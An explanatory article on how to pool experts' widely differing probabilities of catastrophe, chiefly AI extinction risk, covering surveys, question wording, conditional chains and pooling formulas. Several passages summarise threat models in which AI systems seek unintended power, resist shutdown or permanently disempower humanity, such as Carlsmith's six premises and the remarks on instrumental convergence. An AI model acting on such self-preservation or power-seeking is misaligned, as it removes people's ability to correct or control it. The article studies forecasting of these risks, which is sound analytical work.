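# Combining experts' conflicting probabilities into an estimate of catastrophe risk

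## Why experts' risk estimates differ and what has to be combined

The risk of a catastrophe that has never happened is a matter of judgement, because there are no past cases to count as insurers count car accidents. Analysts therefore ask people who study the danger to state a probability, and the answers often differ by a factor of ten, a hundred or more. Governments and funders usually want one figure to plan with, so someone has to combine the answers. Combining several people's probabilities for the same event into one is called pooling. The problem comes up for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI), and published estimates of the risk from AI now lie very far apart.

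In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the chance of AI wiping out humanity was ">10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). A year earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference audience that there was a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). The median member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts surveyed repeatedly by the Forecasting Research Institute, was much less worried, and in May and June 2026 gave a 2% chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). Individual views vary even more widely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports 99.99% from the AI safety scientist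 Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks such an outcome "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

### Different events, different deadlines

Hubinger, Amodei and the LEAP panel estimated different things. Hubinger's figure is for everyone dying before about September 2036. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines LEAP's event as a catastrophe caused by AI that, within five years, kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. Amodei specified neither an event nor a date. When an interviewer asked for a "p(doom)", the industry's shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity or does something comparably final, Amodei objected to the term, gave the 25%, and put the other 75% on things going "really, really well", which leaves no probability for a mediocre future. *The three main doctrines on the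 future of AI* (2025) contains an earlier, slightly more specific statement, in which Amodei gave 10% to 25% for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", including through failures of the AI model and of people, organisations and states. A lasting dictatorship that relies on AI would presumably fit that description, but it would not count for Hubinger, and it would count for LEAP only if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

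People also change or drop the definitions of estimates when they repeat them. In the AIRO announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute restates Amodei's figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but the Axios report it links to gives no time period. Axios does define p(doom) as the destruction of humanity, which partly justifies the word "extinction". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, moves Hubinger's deadline forward to 2030. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is 50% in *The three main doctrines* and 10–20% in the list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Anyone who pools estimates from such lists risks including figures that nobody gave for the event in question.

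LEAP allows a fairly clean check of how much of the spread definitions could account for, because the same panel answered about events of different size in the same weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave 62% for an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages by the end of 2050. For the catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same date, the figure is 2%, about thirty times lower. Deadlines matter almost as much. The panel's figures for the larger event are 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

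Estimates can also differ because studies define "catastrophic" differently. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 types of AI risk in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Under current trajectories, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. LEAP's estimate is 0.3% by 2030, but for a much larger catastrophe. Its threshold corresponds to more than 800 million deaths at today's population, while the Delphi study's starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, according to *Prioritizing risks from AI*. The panels may also disagree about the risk itself, but these two figures aren't enough to tell.

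Hubinger's estimate is for AI killing everyone before 2036, while LEAP's is for AI killing more than 10% of humanity before 2050. If the first event happens, so does the second, so the second must be at least as probable. Hubinger's post therefore implies more than 10% on LEAP's question, over five times the panel's median, and the difference in definitions makes the disagreement look smaller than it is. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, but this figure has no deadline, so the comparison with LEAP is less exact. Amodei's 25% can't be converted in this way, because things can go really badly without mass death. A person could consistently hold 25% for that and 2% for LEAP's event.

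### Probability, odds and chains of premises

A probability is a number between 0 and 1, or between 0% and 100%. An event that can happen only once has no series of trials in which to count a frequency, so its probability expresses how strongly someone expects it.

Odds carry the same information in another form. They are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

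odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or one to four, and 50% gives odds of 1. The two scales nearly coincide for rare events (1% is odds of about 0.0101) but differ widely near certainty. For example, sources report Yampolskiy's estimate differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives it as 99%, *The AI Risk Spectrum* as 99.9% and Scribner's article as 99.99%. These probabilities lie within one percentage point of each other, but the corresponding odds are 99, 999 and 9,999, a hundredfold range, and the implied chance of survival varies by the same factor. The choice of scale matters a good deal when an analyst pools estimates.

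A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if language models reach certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Turning the conditional probability of 1.5% into an overall forecast requires an estimate of how likely those capabilities are. If they are 40% likely, and the risk stays at 0.3% without them, the overall yearly risk is 0.4 × 1.5% + 0.6 × 0.3% = 0.78%.

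Arguments for catastrophe usually have several such steps. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, put one in words that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes: if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment (reliable methods for making an AI pursue what its makers intend), Christiano expects them to lose control of it permanently, and if that happens, most people could die. Each statement that must hold for the catastrophe to follow is a premise. With premises A, B and C the probability of the whole chain is

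P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Christiano attached no numbers to these steps, so the ones here are invented. If the probability is 0.5 for building superintelligence without robust alignment, 0.8 for then losing control of it, and 0.25 for most people then dying, multiplying them gives 0.1, or 10%.

The words "given A" are easy to overlook, and ignoring them can make a risk estimate much too low. For example, a safeguard might fail in 5% of ordinary tests but in 40% of the cases where a serious hazard has arisen, because serious hazards tend to be the ones its designers did not foresee. An expert who enters 0.05 into the chain has used the failure rate from ordinary tests instead of the rate given a serious hazard, and has understated the risk eightfold.

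If five experts give 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 15.6% and the median (the middle answer) is 5%. If the 60% were 90%, the mean would rise to 21.6% and the median would stay at 5%. Answers in real surveys on AI are lopsided in the same way. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. Some respondents saw no danger at all, and others thought such an outcome more likely than not. The mean and median don't show this range of opinion, which is visible only in the distribution, meaning the share of respondents who gave each answer.

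Before hearing the speakers at a public event at Harvard University, the audience gave a different distribution of answers to nearly the same question, with a median in the 40–60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between the surveys mainly to who chose to attend, small changes in the question and its answer format, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys, but cannot separate the effects of these factors.

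Each expert is also uncertain about their own forecast. Asked when something will happen or how large it will be, a careful forecaster gives a range. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for roughly the other half. An analyst who collects only one best guess per person would therefore miss about half of the uncertainty on questions like these.

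### What people disagree about

Pooling formulas are designed for the case where two experts use the same premises and disagree only about how probable one of them is. For example, both may think that a hazard would lead to disaster only if safeguards failed, but one puts the probability of failure at 10% and the other at 50%.

They can also disagree about which premises belong in the model and how they connect. Christiano's chain has a single route to disaster, through loss of control. Amodei's earlier estimate covers several, since it includes harm that people and states do with AI. If loss of control and deliberate misuse are independent and each has a 5% chance, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%. An expert who counts both routes will then give an estimate almost twice that of an expert who counts only loss of control, even though both put the chance of loss of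 control at 5%.

Field found signs of structural disagreement among 111 AI professionals, whose beliefs fell into two clusters. People in the first cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect drives for self-preservation to emerge. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93 on a five-point scale of agreement that one can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Someone firmly in the first cluster may reject the premise "the AI resists shutdown" as a bad description of software, rather than give it a low probability. The survey is better evidence that these beliefs occur together than of how common they are, because only about one in ten of the people Field invited answered, and the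 few safety researchers came mostly from one fellowship programme.

Experts also interpret the question differently. The phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is ambiguous, and two people with identical expectations about the future could answer 5% and 30% because only one of them counts a world where machines run the economy and humans live comfortably without much say. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) has a headline about extinction but includes a statement by Christiano about a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control, which is a different event and is given no number. No formula can correct for such differences, just as averaging one person's chance of rain tomorrow with another's chance of rain this month doesn't give the chance for any particular period. The experts have to be asked again about the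 same event.

Shendruk would not combine the estimates at all. On this view, a p(doom) is a hunch, not a measurement, and combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. Hinton, who gives 10–20%, partly agrees. In an interview that Scribner cites, he called anyone's estimate of this kind a wild guess and a gut feeling. Pooling indeed cannot create evidence that the experts lack, which is a good reason to distrust decimal places but a weaker reason not to combine estimates at all. A legislator who declines to look at any number still acts as if the risk were large or small, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* defends subjective estimates on roughly this ground, as inputs to decisions that somebody will make anyway. Splitting the estimate into premises also helps a little, because people can test some of them, such as whether a given safeguard fails, even when nobody can test the whole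 estimate.

### The four-expert example

In a simple invented example, four experts estimate the probability of the same catastrophe by the same deadline. They all use the same three premises: the hazard arises; given that, safeguards fail; and given both, the damage is catastrophic. Each expert multiplies their three probabilities to get a total probability of catastrophe.

| | Hazard arises | Safeguards fail, given the hazard | Damage is catastrophic, given both | Total |
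|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 50.4% |
| Expert 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 9.6% |
| Expert 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4% |
| Expert 4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05% |

The example assumes that all four experts understand the question and accept the model, so their estimates differ only because they assign different probabilities to the premises. Expert 1 puts the probability of catastrophe at about 50%, while Expert 4 puts it at 0.05%, about 1,000 times lower. They differ by much less on each premise: by a factor of 1.8 on the hazard, 16 on the safeguards and 35 on the damage. Because the model multiplies the premises' probabilities, these factors multiply too, and 1.8 × 16 × 35 is about 1,000. The experts also rank in the same order on every premise, with Expert 1 always the most worried and Expert 4 the least, much as one would expect if general attitudes of the sort Field describes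 influenced their separate answers.

Defensible methods of combining the answers in this table give overall estimates from about 3% to about 15%. The experts' answers are the same in every case, so the range comes entirely from the analyst's choices.

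## Choosing the questions and the panel

An analyst can ask each expert for the total risk in one question, or ask for the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold. In the four-expert example, the single question yields only four totals, so the analyst can't see that the experts nearly agree about the hazard and disagree mainly about the safeguards and the damage. Asking about each premise shows this, but it takes longer, and the questions are harder because, after the first premise, the experts have to suppose something they may think unlikely.

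### Asking premise by premise

A well-known question set of this kind is the six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. They describe one route to catastrophe by 2070, in which people build AI systems that outperform humans at important tasks, make plans, and understand how they could gain power over people. Some of these systems then seek power that nobody meant them to have, and humanity permanently loses control of its future.

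| Premise | Carlsmith's probability, given the premises above it |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
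| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith gave as about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Quite small changes to the premises would double the estimate. If each of the first five probabilities rises by about 15% of its value (65% becomes 75%, 40% becomes 46%), the product passes 10%. Small errors compound in the same way. A respondent who lowers all six answers by a tenth of their value, out of caution or habit, ends up with an estimate 47% too low. Long chains of necessary steps may push estimates down in other ways too.

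Carlsmith's fourth premise has a dollar threshold, so experts who assign it a probability have roughly the same event in mind. The third premise depends on the words "much harder". If one expert gives it 40% and another 70%, they may expect the same engineering difficulties and differ only over what counts as "much".

Splitting a risk into premises doesn't make people agree about it. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of human extinction and similar catastrophes. Two of the claims concern research that makes influenza viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The two teams of scientists behind them used the same simple model, which multiplies the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that biosecurity then fails, but their results differed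 by a factor of more than ten million. Because the model has only two factors, the teams must have differed more than 3,000-fold on at least one of them. That is a huge disagreement, but it is about something specific that the teams could look into.

Analysts can also ask a conditional question without building a whole chain. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts about catastrophe under slow and under rapid AI progress, and their forecasts implied a risk five times higher under rapid progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this was because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. This disagreement, which a single question about the whole risk would have hidden, suggests a premise that an analyst might otherwise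 leave out.

### How answers go wrong

Conditional questions fail when respondents don't assume the condition is true. To answer Carlsmith's fifth premise properly, respondents have to imagine that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and then judge what would happen next. It is much easier to answer from a general sense of how likely the whole scenario is. Doubt about the earlier premises is then counted twice, once in the probabilities given for those premises and again in the answer to the fifth.

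Expert 4 in the example gives the hazard a probability of 50%, and the failure of safeguards, given the hazard, 5%. If the 5% was really Expert 4's probability that the hazard arises and the safeguards fail, the correct conditional probability is 0.05 / 0.5 = 10%, and the total doubles from 0.05% to 0.1%. If the 2% for catastrophic damage was meant as the probability of the entire sequence, the total is 2%, forty times the figure in the table. A question that describes the situation ("It is 2050, the hazard has arisen and the safeguards have failed. How likely is it that ...") makes experts less likely to give a joint probability by mistake.

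People also tend to give round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10% or 50%, and 50% sometimes means only that they have no idea. The median of such answers can stay at 5% while opinions shift, then jump to 10% when a few more people change their answers.

Very small probabilities are the hardest to elicit. On a percentage scale, 1% looks like the smallest sensible answer, so someone who thinks an event is almost impossible may still write 1%. Asking for "1 in X" instead makes 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million equally easy to write. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100 in both formats. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the median was 5% in the percentage format and 1 in 15 million in the "1 in X" format, a 750,000-fold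 difference.

The test changed two things at once, because the "1 in X" version also listed the probabilities of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning. Those examples may have pulled answers down towards their own probabilities, much as the percentage scale pulled answers up. A researcher at the institute replied to the post that this was a problem of measuring low probabilities and should be kept separate from the general influence of wording on surveys. That seems right, and format would presumably matter far less for an event with a 30% chance. But many estimates of catastrophe fall in the range where the problem is severe. Experts may be less sensitive to format than the public, though it would be odd to assume so without trying both formats on part of the panel.

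Some surveys ask respondents to choose a range instead of entering a number, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did with the Harvard audience. Ranges are quick to fill in and discourage false precision, but wide ones are of little use for rare events. A range from 0% to 20% would group Experts 2, 3 and 4 of the example together, although Expert 2's total is almost 200 times Expert 4's.

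Experts can also interpret the same term differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper on the Delphi study, gives two examples of a catastrophic outcome, a million deaths and $100 billion in losses, joined by "or". Meeting the lower threshold is therefore enough, and a single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion of damage. Respondents who were thinking of a million deaths were answering a different question from those who were thinking of the financial losses.

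Even when definitions are careful, the choice between them can change answers a lot. AI Impacts, a research organisation that surveys AI researchers, has asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and also when every occupation will be fully automatable. The median dates were 69 years apart. A researcher from the Forecasting Research Institute objected that tasks and occupations are not obviously the same thing, so some of the gap may be a real difference between the two events, though hardly anyone would have predicted such a large one.

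### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

The best evidence on how wording affects estimates of extinction risk comes from AI Impacts' autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts worded the extinction question in four ways, and each person saw only one of the first three wordings, chosen at random.

| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Mean | Median |
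|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or a comparable, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| The long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task is "extremely bad", for example extinction | nearly all | 9% | 5% |

The second row describes a narrower event than the first, since losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could end humanity. Its probability therefore can't be higher, yet the median is twice as high. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups held very different views beforehand, so the wording is probably responsible. Psychologists have found that people often judge a specific story more probable than the general category it belongs to, and "human inability to control"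 describes one. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the median doubled partly because people gave round numbers, and the mean rose by only about a fifth.

Adding a deadline of 100 years lowered the mean by less than two points and did not change the median. Respondents may think nearly all the risk falls within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline, and their answers don't show which.

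In the last row, respondents assumed that the machines exist and divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median stayed at 5%, but the mean dropped to 9%. Anyone who wanted to give 60% to the worst outcome could see that this left only 40% for the other four, which may have discouraged very high answers. The condition and the outcome also differ from those in the other rows, so the format may not explain the whole drop.

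An analyst who wants one number from this survey can thus report anything from 5% to 19.4%, before any question arises about who answered.

### Who counts as an expert, and who replies

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people to take its survey, and roughly 15% did. Its *FAQ* on the survey's method discusses this response rate. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) reports criticism of how the questions framed the subject, and that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. If people who share that criticism are more likely to decline, the survey overstates concern.

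According to Field's summary of the survey, roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. If researchers with that view were three times as likely to reply as the rest, only about 18% of all those invited would hold it. If they were half as likely to reply, because they were too busy or found the questions painful, the share would be 57%. AI Impacts tried to limit such effects by revealing little about the survey's content beforehand, so a threefold difference in response seems large to me, but it is possible with a response rate of 15%.

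Field's survey of 111 AI professionals shows how the mix of people on a panel can change its result. Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Academics made up two thirds of the sample, and the overall average was 3.13, slightly on the side of agreement. With the same group averages, a panel of half academics and half safety researchers would have averaged 2.42, clearly on the side of disagreement.

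The safety researchers' averages need caution, though, because they seem to come from only seven people. Field reports nine averages, one for each statement in the survey, and all are multiples of 1/7 (for example, 1.57 is 11/7 and 1.29 is 9/7).

Field also asked how well people knew the arguments. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, and much of the case for Carlsmith's third premise rests on it. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start with the basic concepts. Learning the arguments may make people more concerned, but it could equally be that people who are already worried read more about the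 subject, and a survey that measures familiarity and concern at the same time can't distinguish these explanations. Requiring panel members to know the arguments would therefore select for concern, but without that requirement many members would judge a premise without knowing the reasons for it. A short briefing that covers the arguments and the best objections to them would help with both problems.

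Experts' professions may affect their forecasts less than one would guess. In LEAP's first three rounds, which mostly concerned AI progress, only 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. However, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that, in interviews with 25 leading researchers, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the size of that difference.

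The differences grow when the panel consists of people who chose to work on the danger. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed 44 people working on long-term risk from AI. Their median probability was 30% that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. Such a future need not involve anyone's death, so the different definition explains part of the gap from AI Impacts' 5%. The rest is presumably because people who were already worried chose to work in the field, or because people in the field know more about the risk, and people disagree about which.

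For *AI and the future of national security* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed people with another background, US national security professionals, between April and July 2026. Of these, 40% gave at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10 million people by 2050, so the median must be below 5%. LEAP's experts had a median of 2% for a far higher death toll by the same deadline, so the two panels' views could be close together or some way apart.

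The results of a survey that didn't ask for probabilities don't belong in a pool of probabilities, however large the sample. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question about what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "our survey suggests not" in its title. But a researcher can think extinction 5% likely and still name disinformation as the greater worry, because disinformation is already here. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that policy preference while putting the risk at 1%, or for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

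Language models are now a cheap way to fill a panel. Kauk put the first AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers and reports the result in the title as 10%. Letting the models reason for longer hardly changed their estimates. Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgements, since they probably reflect training data that includes the published surveys of experts. An analyst who added them to AI Impacts' respondents would to some extent count the same researchers twice.

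On a small panel, the choice of experts can affect the estimate more than the choice of formula. In the example, the arithmetic mean of the four experts' totals is 15.4%, but it falls to 3.7% without Expert 1.

### The spread within one group

A panel made up of one kind of expert can still give a wide range of answers. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 88 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. Some answered exactly zero, and among the rest, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest. The 29 AI experts' answers ranged from about 0.1% to near certainty, apart from two very low outliers. Their answers for extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

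Probably no one has evidence that separates one in a billion from one in ten billion here. Checking whether a forecaster's one-in-a-million estimates are accurate would take millions of them, and no forecasting record contains that many. Many of the experts who give tiny numbers probably mean "no", with varying emphasis. These numbers barely affect an ordinary average but greatly affect methods that work with ratios, so the analyst has to decide how seriously to take them before choosing a formula.

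### A vote share reported as a probability

A question in LEAP's first round shows how an answer's meaning can change between the questionnaire and the report. The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. Because no instrument measures which scenario has happened, the institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each one as the best match. The institute can check these predictions and reward accurate ones.

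The average forecast for the rapid scenario was 23%. In its announcement, the institute said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

*A major flaw* objected that a share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not give the candidate a 55% chance of winning. Suppose two panelists both answer 23%. One is sure that opinion will be divided and that 23% will choose "rapid", so this panelist gives "rapid" almost no chance of winning a majority. The other expects everyone to agree in the end and thinks there is a 23% chance that they will agree on "rapid", so this panelist gives it a 23% chance of a majority. With the same expected share, the chance that at least half the panel chooses "rapid" could be as high as 46%, if either exactly half the panel or nobody would choose it.

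The mistake would carry through into a risk estimate. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 1% without rapid progress and 5% with it. These figures are invented, but they have the fivefold ratio that LEAP's experts implied. Treating 23% as the probability of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 1.9%, but the same answers are compatible with anything from 1% to 2.8%.

By December 2, 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The post credits a blogger who writes as titotal with convincing the institute.

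The post's other complaint was about the scenarios. Even "slow" progress included AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and respondents could not choose "none of these". *A major flaw* argues that this made fast progress look like the normal case. The institute's researcher replied that "best matching" covers slower worlds too, that other LEAP questions cover a wider range, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. These points may be true, but they don't show that the options had no effect on the answers. Testing that would require giving a different random part of the panel a second version of the question, in which the slowest scenario involves less progress.

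### Checking the raw answers

An analyst can detect many of these errors before pooling the forecasts. The easiest to find are probabilities in the wrong order. Nobody should give a higher probability to extinction through loss of control of AI than to extinction through AI of any kind, or a higher one to a catastrophe by 2050 than to the same catastrophe by 2100. The analyst has to check each person's answers separately, because the medians can be in the right order even when many individuals' answers are not.

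Conditional answers allow a similar test if the questionnaire also asks for the unconditional probability. For a hazard A and a failure of safeguards B,

P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not A) × (1 − P(A))

Expert 1 gives 0.9 for the hazard and 0.8 for failure given the hazard. Failure with the hazard therefore has probability 0.72, and failure without it can have any probability from 0 to 0.1, so Expert 1's unconditional probability of failure must lie between 72% and 82%. If Expert 1 says 50%, at least one of the three answers doesn't mean what the analyst thinks it means. Asking separately for the whole risk also helps, because the analyst can compare it with the product of the premises' probabilities. An expert whose premises multiply to 1.4% but who says 10% when asked directly may have made a slip, or may know of a route to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

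The next step is to check the numbers as typed. In a box that expects percentages, "0.05" could mean 1 in 2,000 or be a mistaken entry for 5%. An expert who enters zero should be asked a follow-up question, such as whether they would accept "less than 1 in a million". If the expert can't be asked, the analyst can replace the zero with several small values in turn and see whether the result changes. If many answers are exactly 50%, the analyst should read any written explanations.

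It also helps to plot the answers by group and to recompute the result with each group left out. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the range that contains the middle half of respondents' forecasts. Earlier charts had shown a few individual forecasts chosen at random.

When an expert's answers contradict each other, the best course is to send them back to the expert, who can say which number to change. Deleting everyone who fails a consistency test is quicker, but it changes the makeup of the panel. If the people who struggle with conditional questions are mostly those who find the scenario far-fetched, deleting their answers will raise the estimate.

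## Rules for combining several probabilities of one event

After cleaning up the experts' answers as far as possible, the analyst chooses a formula to combine them into one probability. In the four-expert example, the totals are 50.4%, 9.6%, 1.4% and 0.05%. Every formula here gives the experts equal weight, though each also has a version with unequal weights.

### Means, medians and trimmed means

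The arithmetic mean, or linear pool, is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts:

mean = (p1 + p2 + ... + pn) / n

In the example, the mean is (50.4 + 9.6 + 1.4 + 0.05) / 4 = 15.4%. It would still be 12.6% if every expert except Expert 1 had answered zero.

With an even number of experts, the median is the midpoint of the middle two answers. In the example these are 9.6% and 1.4%, so the median is 5.5%. The median would stay the same if Expert 1 moved to 99% or Expert 4 moved to one in a billion. However, the midpoint depends on the scale used. In log-odds, the midpoint of the same two answers corresponds to 3.7%.

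A trimmed mean is a compromise between these two. The analyst drops the same number of answers from each end and averages the rest. With four experts, dropping one from each end leaves Experts 2 and 3, and the result is 5.5% again. For the earlier panel of five, who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, it is 5.7%, much closer to the median than to the mean. When most answers are small, dropping the high ones changes the sum much more than dropping the low ones. Here, dropping the 60% reduces the sum of the answers from 78 to 18, and then dropping the 1% reduces it only to 17.

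### The geometric mean of odds

To take the geometric mean of odds, the analyst first converts each of the n probabilities p into odds, p / (1 − p). The analyst then multiplies the odds together, takes the n-th root g, and converts g back into a probability, g / (1 + g).

The four experts' odds are 1.016, 0.1062, 0.0142 and 0.0005. Their product is about 0.000000766, the fourth root of that is 0.0296, and 0.0296 / 1.0296 gives 2.9%.

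An equivalent method is to average the logarithms of the odds, so the rule is also called the logarithmic pool. The four natural logarithms are 0.02, −2.24, −4.25 and −7.60. Their average is −3.52, and e^−3.52 is 0.0296 again. Neyman (2024) suggests in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that this is the most natural way to see the rule. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, evidence multiplies a person's odds by some factor, so it adds a fixed amount to their log-odds. If the experts began from the same estimate, the logarithmic pool is therefore the opinion of an imaginary expert whose evidence is as strong as the average of theirs.

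Some analysts take the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the odds. In the example, this gives 2.4% for the catastrophe and 81.5% for no catastrophe, which don't add up to 100%. Rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 2.9% for the catastrophe, the same result as the geometric mean of the odds.

### What one extreme answer does

The formulas roughly agree for moderate probabilities. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives the example of three weather models that estimate the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The mean is 35% and the geometric mean of odds is 31%.

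The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds give very different results when some estimates are tiny. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.04%. If the second expert says 1 in 10,000 instead, the arithmetic mean barely changes, to 5.005%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.33%.

Changing one answer at a time in the four-expert example has similar effects:

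| | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 15.4% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Expert 4 says 1 in a billion | 15.4% | 5.5% | 0.11% |
| Expert 1 says 99% | 27.5% | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| Expert 1 says 99.99% | 27.8% | 5.5% | 22.8% |

In the second row, one person's very low number cuts the geometric mean of odds by a factor of 26, although the other three numbers are unchanged. The last two rows use the lowest and highest figures that different publications give for Roman Yampolskiy. Using the highest instead of the lowest barely changes the arithmetic mean but nearly triples the geometric mean of odds.

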